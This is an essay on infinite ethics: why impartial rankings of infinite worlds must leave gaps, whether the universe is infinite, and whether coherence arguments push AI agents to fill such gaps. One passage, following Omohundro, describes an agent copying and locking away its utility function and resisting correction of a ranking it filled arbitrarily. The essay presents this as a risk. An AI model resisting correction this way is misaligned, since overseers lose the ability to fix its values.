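# Whether coherence arguments push AI agents to rank infinite worlds they cannot compare

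## Infinite worlds, incomplete rankings and the pressure to complete them

Infinite ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies how to compare possible worlds containing infinitely many people. Many of its results are negative. Some pairs of infinite worlds cannot be ranked by any rule that is both impartial between people and sensitive to how well each person fares. Anyone who holds to such a rule therefore has an incomplete ranking: for some pairs, neither world is at least as good as the other.

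A different literature, in decision theory and AI safety, treats gaps in an agent's ranking as a weakness. According to this argument, an agent with gaps will sometimes accept trades that leave it worse off by its own standards, and a capable AI system would fill its gaps by ranking everything. Little work connects the two literatures. If both are right, an AI agent that cares about infinite worlds will face pressure to rank pairs of worlds that impartial concern for welfare cannot rank, and it will need some other basis for ranking them.

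### Why adding up welfare fails

In a finite world, a utilitarian can compare outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare. Five people who each enjoy 10 units a year for 50 years enjoy 2,500 units in total, whether we add year by year or person by person. In *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, Askell (2018) shows what happens to this sum when there are infinitely many years or people.

Comparing infinite totals can miss large differences between options. The philosopher Krister Segerberg imagined a firm that lasts forever and must choose between a policy earning 1 a year and a policy earning 1,000,000 a year. Both totals are infinite, so adding up the earnings makes the policies equal, although the second earns more every year. The same problem arises when adding up welfare across people. If infinitely many people each have welfare 1, multiplying everyone's welfare by a million or reducing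 one person's welfare to zero leaves the total unchanged.

When some lives contain suffering, the total can also depend on the order of addition. Askell uses Cain's example of the Sphere of Suffering. Infinitely many immortal people stand at fixed places in an infinite space. A sphere one foot across appears and grows by a foot a year; everyone inside it suffers and everyone outside it is happy. At any moment, only finitely many people are inside the sphere and infinitely many are happy outside, so someone who adds moment by moment gets an infinitely good total. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone, so each person is happy for a finite time and then suffers forever. Someone who adds life by life therefore gets an infinitely bad total for the same world.

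Adding up the person-by-person differences between two worlds handles the case of Segerberg's firm, but not every case. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, use an argument they credit to Askell to prove that any ranking that meets two conditions must leave some pairs of worlds uncompared. The first condition is that the ranking counts a change as an improvement whenever someone gains and nobody loses. The second is that the ranking stays the same when people swap places in the same way in both worlds.

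### Is the universe infinite?

Askell gives two cosmological arguments for an infinite population. The shorter one starts from the shape of space. In the simplest models, flat or negatively curved space is infinite, and if every sufficiently large region has some fixed chance of producing people, infinitely many regions should produce infinitely many people. Askell relied on data from the WMAP and Planck satellites, which pointed to zero curvature in the observable universe.

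Later measurements have not changed this much. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) combines distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument with data on the cosmic microwave background, and obtains a curvature parameter of 0.0021 ± 0.0011. Zero would mean that space is flat, and a positive value that it is negatively curved. The result is a little under two standard deviations from flat, in the direction that favours an infinite space. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) reports the same slight preference, but notes that the 2018 Planck data alone favoured positive curvature, which would make space finite.

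In any case, curvature cannot settle whether space is infinite. In *The Topology of the Universe*, Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) call the belief that it can a long-standing misconception. A flat space may wrap round on itself, so that a traveller who went far enough in one direction would return to where she started, and such a space can be finite. Three decades of searching have produced no definitive evidence of wrapping, but the searches exclude only some shapes, sizes and positions of the observer. Askell gave the same caveat in a footnote, and it still applies.

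The other route, which Askell thought perhaps more compelling, is inflation, a burst of exponential expansion very early in the history of the universe. In some models inflation is eternal, which *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) defines as some portion of the universe inflating at any time, even in the far future. In these models, the expansion slows in some places and leaves infinitely many pockets of ordinary space, infinitely many of which suit life.

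The physics of this route is less certain than that of the first. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) polled 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. Of these, 50.8% chose inflation as the best explanation of puzzles such as the uniformity of the early universe. The respondents volunteered, so the figure does not measure opinion among physicists at large, and the question was about inflation in general, not eternal inflation specifically. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025), a review of what string theory may rule out in cosmology, cites an argument by Banks that eternal inflation would need an infinite-dimensional space of quantum states, while the entropy of the universe appears to be finite. The review also lists concrete models in which eternal inflation occurs.

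Nobody knows whether the universe contains infinitely many people. An agent that assigns probabilities to cosmological hypotheses has no good reason to give this one zero probability, and Askell argues that many of the ethical problems arise even for someone who thinks an infinite population is extremely unlikely.

### Ties, gaps and completions

A ranking is complete when, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. One option is then better, or the two are tied, meaning each is at least as good as the other. An incomplete ranking has at least one gap, a pair in which neither option is at least as good as the other.

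Ties and gaps look alike to an onlooker, since in both cases the agent has no preference and may pick either option. The difference shows when one option is slightly improved. Suppose a woman is choosing between a flat near her work and one near her sister, and prefers neither. The landlord of the flat near her work then cuts the rent by £5 a month. If the flats were tied, she would now prefer that one, because anything better than one of two tied options is also better than the other. If she still has no preference, although she would certainly rather pay £5 less for the same flat, then the flats were never tied and her ranking has a gap. A larger improvement may still give her a preference, and £500 off might well do so. The gap also need not come from ignorance, since she may know everything about both flats.

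A completion is a ranking that keeps every strict preference of the incomplete one and fills all its gaps. The woman can complete hers in five ways. She can rank the flat in her sister's neighbourhood above the other flat at the reduced rent, level with that option, between the reduced-rent and full-rent options, level with the full-rent option, or below both. Her original preferences don't favour any of the five over the others.

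### Omohundro's argument

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent's preferences allow at each step but that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept. Decision theorists use money pumps as evidence against a pattern of preferences, because an agent with those preferences can end up worse off by its own standards without any bad luck.

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving software, brought this style of argument to AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on the rational agent of John von Neumann's economics. His *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) gives an everyday example. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro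 calls such a weakness a vulnerability, and holds that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as a maximiser of expected utility. Such an agent assigns each outcome a utility, weights the utilities by their probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. If each pound were worth one unit of utility, a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails would have an expected utility of 3.

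Omohundro adds that evolution removes irrationality only in the situations that animals actually meet, whereas a self-improving system would look for its weak points in advance. Omohundro does not extend this contrast to infinite worlds, but it matters there. No one is ever likely to offer an agent one infinite world in exchange for another, but a system that examines every possible situation would consider that trade before anyone offered it.

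Behind the argument stands a theorem of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives a version with four axioms about an agent's preferences between options, where an option may be a gamble:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or counts them as tied.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A no lower than B, and B no lower than C, also ranks A no lower than C.
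- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B to the gamble when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third option C to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Completeness is needed because an agent that ranks options by a single number can compare any two of them: either one option's number is larger or the two are equal. The other three axioms do not imply completeness. Imagine an agent that scores every outcome on two scales and scores a gamble by its average on each. It prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher on both scales, and counts them as tied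 only if they score the same on both. This agent satisfies transitivity, continuity and independence, but it cannot rank two options when the scales order them differently.

In the talk, Omohundro describes vulnerabilities that come from circular preferences, from bets with known odds, such as roulette, and from bets with unknown odds, such as horse races. Leaving two worlds uncompared involves none of these. Showing that such gaps make an agent vulnerable therefore requires a money pump that targets them specifically. Bales suspects that one succeeds, at least for predicting what AI systems will do, although Elliott Thornley has argued that none does.

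Later writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, developed Omohundro's idea into a prediction, which Bales reconstructs as follows. An agent that breaks any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and an agent open to guaranteed losses is not fully competent. Advanced AI will therefore satisfy the axioms, including completeness. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that alignment researchers have traditionally assumed this.

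Bales rejects the argument as it stands, because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest argument shows only that certain agents who violate that axiom would pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small, which may be strange but isn't a guaranteed loss. This does little to defend incomplete rankings, because an agent could violate continuity and still rank every pair of worlds. The case for completeness therefore has to be judged separately.

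### Three separate questions

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether rationality requires complete preferences, whether anything would push an agent towards them, and whether the ranking the agent reached would be arbitrary.

Whether rationality requires completeness is a question about how an agent ought to be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not comply with expected utility theory. Even if they are wrong, a machine might keep its incomplete preferences unless something made it complete them. For this reason Bales, who aims to predict AI behaviour, sets questions of irrationality aside.

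Whether an agent faces pressure to complete its ranking depends on which trades it expects, what it can commit to beforehand, and how its developers train it. It could face this pressure even if rationality doesn't require a complete ranking. For example, training that rewards a definite answer to every comparison might produce a complete ranking in an agent that had no reason to have one.

An argument for having some complete ranking does not determine which one, so the choice may also be arbitrary. This hardly matters with the two flats, but a result that Goodman and Lederman prove makes it serious with infinite worlds. Suppose an agent starts by counting any change as an improvement if someone gains and no one else loses. Any completion keeps that judgement, since a completion keeps every strict preference. The completed ranking therefore cannot be impartial, and its order for some pair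 of worlds would change if people merely swapped places in both. Some of these rankings at least follow a principle, such as counting outwards from a chosen point in space. But if a ranking depended on which comparison the agent happened to meet first, there would be no reason to prefer it to its reverse.

Such a ranking would do less harm if it remained open to correction, but Omohundro gives a reason to doubt that it would. An agent judges a proposed change to its utility function by its current function, and the behaviour that would follow the change tends to look bad by that standard. Omohundro argues that the agent will therefore do everything it can to protect the function, including making copies and locking them in safe places. This reasoning applies equally to preferences that designers gave the agent and those it picked up while closing gaps. A ranking that nobody chose on its merits,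 perhaps fixed by the order in which certain offers arrived, could then govern every later choice between infinite worlds. If someone later found a good reason to rank the worlds a particular way, an agent that had kept its gaps could still adopt that ranking, while one that had filled them and locked the result would have a motive to resist the correction.

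## Two infinite populations that no impartial rule can rank

Two levels of welfare are enough to produce a gap in the ranking of infinite worlds. Suppose the same people, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, exist in every world. In world E, even-numbered people have welfare 1 and odd-numbered people have welfare 0. World O swaps these two levels. World E− is E with person 0's welfare lowered to 0, and O− is O with person 1's welfare lowered to 0.

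| Person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| O | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| E− | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| O− | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

The numbers are only names and don't indicate who was born first or who lives next to whom. An impartial ranking cannot count E and O as equally good, even though they look that way at first sight.

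### The proof

Askell's argument, in Goodman and Lederman's short version, rests on transitivity and the two conditions already described, which are called Strong Pareto (a world is better if somebody gains and nobody loses) and Permutation Invariance (rearranging the people in both worlds in the same way never changes how the two rank). Suppose that some ranking meets these conditions and compares E with O.

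Suppose E is better than O. Let each person 2k exchange welfare with person 2k+1, so that person 0 exchanges with person 1, person 2 with person 3, and so on. This turns E into O and O into E. By Permutation Invariance, O is then better than E, which contradicts the supposition. The same exchange shows that O cannot be better than E.

The remaining possibility is that O and E are equally good. E is better than E− by Strong Pareto, because person 0 does better in E and everyone else does equally well. So if O is exactly as good as E, O is also better than E−. Now suppose person 0's welfare stays the same while person 1 swaps welfare with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on. The people with welfare 1 in O are 1, 3, 5 and so on. After the swap they are 2, 4, 6 and so on, so O becomes E−. The same swap turns E− into O. By Permutation Invariance, E− is therefore better than O, which is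 again a contradiction.

So the ranking must leave O uncompared with both E and E−, even though E− is strictly worse than E, much like the two flats before and after the rent cut. The second exchange shows that neither O nor E− is better than the other. They can't be tied either, because E would then be better than O, which the first exchange rules out. Of the six pairs among the four worlds, Strong Pareto ranks two, E over E− and O over O−, and the other four are left uncompared.

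Goodman and Lederman note that the result holds for any two different welfare levels, not just 0 and 1, so an impartial rule still could not rank E and O if the fortunate people had welfare 1,000,000.

### Rearranging one world or both

Full anonymity is a more familiar idea of impartiality, on which any rearrangement of welfare among people leaves a world equally good. It contradicts Strong Pareto even without using O. Suppose we rearrange E so that each even-numbered person's welfare goes to the next even-numbered person, person 0 gets the welfare of person 1, person 1 gets that of person 3, person 3 gets that of person 5, and so on. The result is E−, so full anonymity makes E and E− equally good, although person 0 is worse off in E− and nobody is better off.

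Askell adapts a more striking case from Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero. A world contains one person for every integer, including the negative ones, and each person's welfare equals their integer. If everyone's welfare then rises by one unit, each integer is still the welfare level of exactly one person. Full anonymity therefore implies that the world is no better, even though everyone in it is better off.

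Permutation Invariance avoids this conflict because it rearranges both worlds at once. If we apply the rearrangement that turned E into E− to both worlds, E becomes E−, and E− becomes a world in which only 4, 6, 8 and so on have welfare 1. The only person who does worse in the second world is now person 2 instead of person 0, and nobody does better, so Strong Pareto ranks the pair the same way as before. Full anonymity implies Permutation Invariance, but the reverse is not true. Goodman and Lederman point to the "bare Pareto" ranking, which counts a world as better only when somebody gains and nobody loses. This ranking gives nobody special treatment and satisfies Permutation Invariance, yet it violates full anonymity.

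Askell argues that full anonymity goes wrong because it ignores whether a person in one world is the same person as someone in the other, which we need to know to tell whether anyone has gained or lost. It is right to ignore who particular people are, since an impartial ranking should not depend on that. If we had complete descriptions of two worlds, except for whether one inhabitant was Barack Obama or a perfect duplicate of him, we should not need to know which before ranking them.

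Economists often use a weaker condition, Finite Anonymity, which covers only rearrangements of finitely many people. It is compatible with Strong Pareto, but unlike Permutation Invariance, it permits explicit rules that rank E above O because the fortunate people in E come earlier in a list.

### How much an impartial ranking can compare

The Pareto ranking alone leaves more gaps than necessary. It cannot compare a world in which a thousand people have welfare 1 and everyone else has 0 with a world in which only one person, not among the thousand, has welfare 1. An impartial agent can fill some of these gaps with what Goodman and Lederman call the sum preorder. A preorder is a transitive ranking that may have gaps.

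This rule compares two worlds by subtracting each person's welfare in the second from their welfare in the first and adding up the differences. The first world is at least as good as the second if and only if the total is the same in every order of addition and is either a non-negative number or plus infinity.

For E and E− the differences are 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. They add up to 1 in any order, so E is better. For E and O the differences are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Adding two gains for every loss makes the total rise without limit, while adding two losses for every gain makes it fall without limit. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the rule does not rank E and O.

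Goodman and Lederman prove that when every person has either 0 or 1, the sum preorder is the largest ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance. If any such ranking counts one world as at least as good as another, the sum preorder does too. So no impartial rule that satisfies Strong Pareto can compare the worlds that the sum preorder leaves unranked.

With more than two levels, the theorem needs a third axiom, Quasi-Independence. A blend of worlds averages each person's welfare across them, so if Ann has 4 in one world and 0 in another, she has 2 in an equal blend of the two. Under Quasi-Independence, if one world is at least as good as another and we blend each with the same third world in the same proportions, the first blend is at least as good as the second.

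An example shows what the axiom adds. Let D be a world in which the even-numbered people have 2 and the odd-numbered people have 0, and compare it with O. Infinitely many people do better in D by 2 and infinitely many do worse by 1. Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance alone would allow a ranking to put D above O. The central idea of Goodman and Lederman's proof, applied to this pair, shows why Quasi-Independence forbids it:

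1. Suppose D is at least as good as O, and blend each of them equally with E. The blend with D gives the even-numbered people 1.5 and the rest 0. The blend with O gives everyone 0.5. By Quasi-Independence, the blend with D is at least as good.
2. Divide the population into four infinite groups. A rearrangement can move all the 1.5s to any one of the groups and leave the other three at 0. It makes no difference to the world in which everyone has 0.5. By Permutation Invariance, each of the four resulting worlds is at least as good as 0.5 for everyone.
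3. Blend the four worlds equally. Everyone now has a quarter of 1.5, which is 0.375. By Quasi-Independence, 0.375 for everyone is at least as good as 0.5 for everyone, and this contradicts Strong Pareto.

With more groups, the argument still works if the even-numbered people have a million in D. If there are finitely many levels, the sum preorder fails to rank two populations exactly when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose in going from one to the other, whatever the size of the gains and losses.

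An egalitarian could resist this conclusion by rejecting Quasi-Independence. Goodman and Lederman derive that axiom from two conditions on gambles. The first is half of the independence axiom, and the second counts two gambles as equally good whenever each person has the same expected welfare in both. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 1 each or 0 each, and another decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. Each person expects 0.5 in both tosses, so the second condition counts them as equally good, but an egalitarian may prefer the first toss because Ann and Bob always get the same amount.

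The theorem also fails if a single world may contain infinitely many different levels. Suppose infinitely many people gain 1 each, while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The gains and the losses both add up to infinity, so the sum preorder cannot rank the change. Goodman and Lederman construct a ranking that satisfies all three axioms and counts the change as an improvement. It is not known whether a largest ranking exists in this setting. E and O have only two levels, so neither this limit nor the dispute over Quasi-Independence affects the gap between them.

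### What an agent changes by filling the gap

An agent that starts with the bare Pareto ranking can fill some of its gaps without violating Strong Pareto or Permutation Invariance. For example, it can decide that a thousand people at welfare 1 are better than one person at welfare 1. It cannot fill the gap between E and O this way, because any transitive completion violates Permutation Invariance.

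If the agent ranks E above O, it can justify that ranking only by which people do well, because the two worlds match in how many people do well, how well they do and how many do badly. If it ranks E and O as equal, it must rank O above E−, even though one exchange of welfare turns each of these worlds into the other.

The agent also could not fill the gap by learning more. A doctor who cannot say which of two drugs is better can run a trial, but the description of E and O already gives everyone's welfare in both worlds, and Askell stresses that the gap would remain for someone who knew every fact. The agent might learn where the people live, but this would help only if it cared about where welfare occurs as well as who has it. To fill the gap, the agent would therefore have to change what it values. That change could be an improvement, and several philosophers have argued that one of the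 axioms should be rejected.

### Giving weight to places and times

The most developed alternative adds up welfare by place and time instead of by person. The expansionist view compares the total welfare in each world within a region that grows outwards from some point at a steady rate through space and time. One world is better than another if, for every starting point and rate of growth, its total stays higher once the region is large enough.

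Askell gives an example that makes expansionism attractive. Infinitely many islands have four inhabitants each. In one world, Clement, three people on every island are happy and one is miserable. In another, Stormy, the inhabitants are entirely different people, and one person on every island is happy and three are miserable. Clement seems clearly better, and expansionism ranks it higher. *Infinite aggregation* (Wilkinson 2020) defends a view of this kind, arguing that counting by persons leaves many realistic cases uncompared.

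An expansionist can reject Permutation Invariance without favouring particular people. Reassigning welfare levels among people who stay where they are also changes where the welfare is located, which may matter to an expansionist. Whether expansionism ranks E and O therefore depends on where everyone lives.

Askell replies with two more island worlds. Balmy has three happy people and one miserable person on every island, and Blustery has one happy person and three miserable ones, but the same people live in both worlds. Everyone who is happy in Balmy is also happy in Blustery, and infinitely many people who are miserable in Balmy are happy in Blustery. This is possible because infinitely many happy people can live three to an island or be spread more thinly. Expansionism ranks Balmy higher although nobody is better off there. It also implies that we could make a world worse by moving happy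 people further apart, even if they stayed just as happy.

An expansionist might instead count by place only when two worlds have no inhabitants in common. Askell shows that this fails too. Suppose Clement is at least as good as Stormy, and imagine a duplicate of each world, with Stormy's people living in the duplicate of Clement and Clement's people living in the duplicate of Stormy. We can assign people to roles so that, by Pareto, Stormy is better than the duplicate of Clement and the duplicate of Stormy is better than Clement. The duplicates differ from the originals only in who fills each role, so the duplicate of Clement is at least as good as the duplicate of Stormy. Clement would then be better than itself, because it is at least as good as Stormy, which is better than the duplicate of Clement, which is at least as good as the duplicate of Stormy, which is better than Clement.

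Some philosophers would object that people cannot swap roles so freely, for example because nobody could have had different parents. This objection may block some of Askell's arguments about duplicates, but it doesn't block the proof about E and O, which requires only that the worlds E, O and E− are possible.

Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, looks for a middle way between counting by persons and counting by times. On this view, what matters is the welfare of whoever is born at a given time. Suppose one person lives in each period, and a society must either conserve a resource or deplete it. Conservation gives everyone welfare 2. Depletion gives the first two people 3 and everyone after them 1. The choice also affects who is born, so no one exists in both futures. Conservation is surely better, but existing rules that count by persons cannot rank it higher, because no one gains or loses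 from the choice. Jonsson can compare whoever is born third under conservation with whoever is born third under depletion, and so on for every later birth.

This is a serious objection to counting only by persons, but it depends on futures that contain different people, whereas E and O contain the same ones. For futures with the same people, Jonsson adapts a case from Askell in which infinitely many frozen embryos await incubation. Living conditions alternate between poor and good from one lifetime to the next. By incubating the embryos in a different order, we can give one person a good life instead of a poor one and make nobody worse off. By Pareto this is an improvement, even though conditions in every period are the same as before. Jonsson finds it odd that the order should matter, but a defender of Pareto can accept the result because one person gets a better life and nobody gets a worse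 one. Jonsson also assumes that births happen at fixed times, and leaves for later the question of how to compare futures when people are born a second earlier in one of them.

A more direct way to reject Permutation Invariance is to favour some people over others. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that a rational agent who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some more than others. It concludes that, on an approach that starts from individuals, value is fundamentally relative to the agent. If so, two agents might rank E and O oppositely without either being mistaken. Askell objects to rankings that depend on particular identities because they seem ad hoc, like ranking worlds by how happy Obama is in them. A parent has a reason to favour a particular child, but an agent with no ties to anyone in E or O has no comparable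 reason to favour the even-numbered people.

### Rejecting Pareto

Without Strong Pareto, an agent could adopt full anonymity and count E, O and E− as equally good. Hamkins and Montero defend a similar view, that a world is exactly as good as any other with the same structure and pattern of welfare. In their example, Dan and Daniela both travel for eternity from hell to heaven, with welfare rising by one unit a day. Dan is always a day ahead, so he is better off on any given day. But the two lives contain the same sequence of experiences, so it seems that we should not mind which we live.

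Askell answers that the example counts against comparing lives day by day, not against comparing worlds person by person. *Infinite Utilitarianism* also defends a weak form of Pareto against Hamkins and Montero. Their position has a clear drawback in the case of E and E−. If the two are equally good, an agent that could raise person 0 from 0 to 1 without making anyone else worse off would not improve the world by doing so.

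Derek Parfit's view of persons poses a deeper challenge to Pareto. He argued that a person is nothing over and above a series of connected physical and mental events. If so, it is natural to care about the quality of experiences and not about whose they are, and Pareto, which compares how the same person fares in different worlds, loses much of its appeal. Askell replies that one can accept Parfit's account of persons and still hold that lives matter morally. She adds that a view based on experiences would rank even fewer infinite worlds unless it ordered the experiences, and that ordering them by place or time would bring back the problems of expansionism.

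Egalitarians sometimes reject Pareto because a gain to one person can make a distribution less equal. This objection has little force against ranking E above E−. The person who gains rises from the bottom level to one that infinitely many others already enjoy, and average differences in welfare, a common measure of inequality, are not well defined in these worlds. The survey essay *On infinite ethics* concludes more broadly that proposals for ranking infinite worlds tend to leave many choices unranked, conflict with principles like Pareto, or both.

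### Rejecting transitivity

The last option is to treat every gap in the sum preorder as a tie. E is then as good as O, O is as good as E−, and E is better than E−. This complete ranking satisfies both Strong Pareto and Permutation Invariance, and "better than" never forms a cycle. Its only failure is that ties are not transitive, so two worlds each tied with O need not be tied with each other.

Larry Temkin's general reason to expect such failures is that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. In Askell's example, someone might compare two finance jobs mainly by salary, but compare a finance job with an arts job mainly by how pleasant the work is, and end up with circular preferences. Similarly, places might matter when comparing worlds with different inhabitants but not when comparing worlds with the same ones.

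Askell doubts that this explains the cases with infinite populations. If two considerations really mattered, each judgement should still seem right after we notice that the judgements form a circle. But once we see that people would be better off in the duplicate of Stormy than in Clement, the judgement that Clement is better than Stormy loses its appeal. She also cites John Broome's argument that "better than" is the comparative of "good", as "taller than" is of "tall", and that comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic. If E is as good as O and O is as good as E−, then E is as good as E−.

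Broome's argument would not apply to an agent that used the ranking only to guide its choices and made no claim about goodness. But such an agent would still be willing to exchange E for O and then O for E−, and so end up with a world it ranks strictly below E.

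## Curing fifty people: how often an agent's choices fall in a gap

Askell describes an ordinary-looking choice with the same structure as the choice between E and O, so a gap of this kind could matter even though nobody will ever offer an agent E or O. An agent can cure fifty sick people, without losing anything itself, or leave them sick. Some of those who recover will have different children than they would have had otherwise, and the difference spreads until the two acts lead to entirely different future populations, both infinite.

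If the agent cures the fifty, they each have welfare 1, and the later population contains infinitely many people with 1 and infinitely many with 0. If it leaves them sick, they each have 0. The later population again contains infinitely many people with 1 and infinitely many with 0, but none of these later people would exist if the agent had cured the fifty. Only the fifty exist either way, and all of them do better with the cure, so surely the agent should cure them.

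### Why the two outcomes are incomparable

To compare worlds with different inhabitants, Askell uses the Weak People Criterion, a rule adapted from Frank Arntzenius. It works like the sum preorder, except that it counts a person who doesn't exist in a world as having 0 there. Curing the fifty patients contributes a gain of 50. The happy people who exist only with the cure contribute an infinite gain, and those who exist only without it contribute an infinite loss. The total depends on the order of addition, so the criterion doesn't rank the two worlds.

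No other impartial rule that respects Strong Pareto can do better. Impartiality here has to cover different populations, which means that putting other people into the same roles in both worlds must not change how the worlds rank. C1 is the outcome of curing the fifty people, and S1 is the outcome of leaving them sick.

Suppose S1 is at least as good as C1. Let the later people of C1 trade roles with the later people of S1, happy with happy and unhappy with unhappy. This gives a new sick world, with the later people of C1, and a new cured world, with the later people of S1. By impartiality, the new sick world is at least as good as the new cured one. But C1 is better than the new sick world, since the fifty are better off and everyone else is equally well off. The new cured world is better than S1 for the same reason. C1 is therefore better than S1, which contradicts the supposition.

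It is harder to see why C1 is not at least as good as S1. The argument relies on the fact that infinitely many happy people can lose their happiness while infinitely many others keep theirs:

1. Suppose C1 is at least as good as S1. Lower infinitely many of the happy people in S1 to 0 and leave infinitely many happy. Call the result C2. By Strong Pareto, S1 is better than C2.
2. C2 has infinitely many people with 1 and infinitely many with 0, just like C1. It can therefore be the cured world of a new pair, with fifty of its happy people as the patients. In the matching sick world, S2, those fifty have 0 and the later population is different. By impartiality, C2 is at least as good as S2.
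3. Treat S2 in the same way to get C3 and S3. S2 is better than C3, and C3 is at least as good as S3.
4. Choose the people so that S3 has the same inhabitants as C1. We can arrange the welfare levels so that infinitely many of them do better in S3 and nobody does worse. S3 is then better than C1, and going round the whole circle makes C1 better than itself.

An agent with this ranking can still reject some acts. Suppose it could also cure the fifty in a way that lowers the welfare of fifty of their happy descendants from 1 to 0. The ordinary cure is better than this harmful one, because the same people would exist after either, and the harmful cure would leave fifty of them worse off and nobody better off. But the harmful cure, like the ordinary one, is incomparable with leaving the fifty sick, so making the cure fifty units worse does not make it worse than doing nothing.

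Askell expects such gaps to be very common. If people can have any finite level of welfare, a typical infinite world will contain infinitely many people at each level, and for most pairs of such worlds the same kind of argument will work in both directions.

### Allowed by default or forbidden by default

An agent with gaps in its ranking needs a rule for choosing between acts whose outcomes it can't compare. It might treat every act as allowed unless another available act has a better outcome. In a finite world, this is the utilitarian instruction to produce as much welfare as possible. In Askell's case, it rules out only the costly cure, so the agent may leave the fifty people sick.

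The permissive rule looks worse when the harm is torture instead of untreated illness. Askell describes a choice between letting fifty people live happily and imprisoning and torturing them. If the choice also changes who exists in the infinite future, the outcomes can have the same pattern of welfare as in the cure case, and the rule then allows the torture.

The agent might instead permit an act only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. This rule forbids all three acts in the cure case. Askell says that one incomparable pair rules out every act. That is slightly too strong, since a third act could be better than both, but an agent choosing between infinite futures will rarely have such an act.

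Both rules create pressure to rank more pairs, even without exploitation. Omohundro's driver loses fuel by going in circles, whereas an agent that follows the permissive rule may lose nothing, but its concern for welfare gives it no reason to cure anyone. An agent that follows the strict rule has no permissible option. A developer who saw either behaviour would have a reason to build a more decisive agent.

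Philosophers already respond to this pressure when they choose between theories. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, observe that writers on infinite worlds usually consider a theory refuted if it implies that no real option is better than any other. They also expect that many people would give up an otherwise plausible extension of utilitarianism if it left most real choices unranked.

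Adding a principle does not always make outcomes comparable. Askell considers one that favours the outcome with the higher midpoint of welfare levels, but the midpoint is the same whether or not the agent cures the fifty people. Discounting welfare that is far away in space or time would settle more cases, though it would make distance matter morally.

### When effects are finite

The problem disappears if the choice affects only finitely many people. Suppose the patients' family lines die out after a thousand years, and from then on the same people exist with the same welfare whatever the agent did. The patients gain 50 in total. The later people who exist only if the agent cures them have a total welfare of 900, and those who exist only if it doesn't have a total of 870. The differences add up to 80 in any order, because everyone else contributes zero. Askell points out that an agent whose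 acts all have finite effects can rank all of them, even in an infinite universe.

This removes only the gaps that come from infinite populations. According to the blog post *Incomparability Implies Nihilism*, driving to the store indirectly changes the identities of billions of later people. If many of them replace people with whom they are incomparable, the drive is neither better nor worse than staying at home. An agent whose values have gaps between finite goods would therefore need another remedy.

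Physics gives some support to the idea that an agent's effects are finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that no influence travels faster than light, and that the universe seems to be heading for heat death, a state too uniform to support life as we know it. Together these limits mean that the people we can affect all live within a finite region. Askell cites Arntzenius for the view that, in a relativistic world with an infinite future, our sphere of influence is naturally infinite. The two claims are compatible, since an infinite region may contain only finitely many people.

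Tarsney and Wilkinson also list ways the effects could be infinite. Our universe might give rise to others, as in a model by the physicist Lee Smolin. A future civilisation might complete infinitely many computations in a finite time and use them to simulate infinitely many minds. Or random fluctuations after heat death might produce brains, and occasionally whole galaxies, forever. Tarsney and Wilkinson think the fluctuations come closest to following from established physics, though only on some versions of the standard cosmological model.

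Even if the fluctuations occur, an agent may be able to ignore them. A slight change in gravity today could alter which brains appear after heat death, but nobody can predict how. *Chaos, add infinitum* treats such long-lasting, unpredictable effects as one threat to theories that add up welfare, and the infinite population as another. Tarsney and Wilkinson deal with both by comparing probabilities. For each possible person and each level of welfare, they take the probability that the person has that level under each of two acts, and multiply the difference by the level. They then add up the results, and rank the acts only if the order of addition doesn't matter.

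A possible person whose chances are the same under both acts adds nothing to this total. In Askell's case, if the agent has no idea which distant people would result from which act, those people add nothing and the fifty patients contribute 50, so the method favours the cure. An agent can therefore know that its choice will change infinitely many lives and still have a clear ranking of its options, though Askell argues that choices under risk raise a similar puzzle.

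The method cannot rank an agent's options when the agent can predict opposite effects on infinitely many people. Suppose there will be an infinite society, and the agent can raise the chance that it has egalitarian values from 49% to 50%. With those values, its members alternately have 3 and 4. Without them, they alternately have 2 and 6. The egalitarian future gives infinitely many people 1 more and infinitely many others 2 less, so the order of addition matters again. Other infinite effects are easy to rank. For example, by the same method, it is an improvement to raise the chance that infinitely many people with good lives will exist from 50% to 51%.

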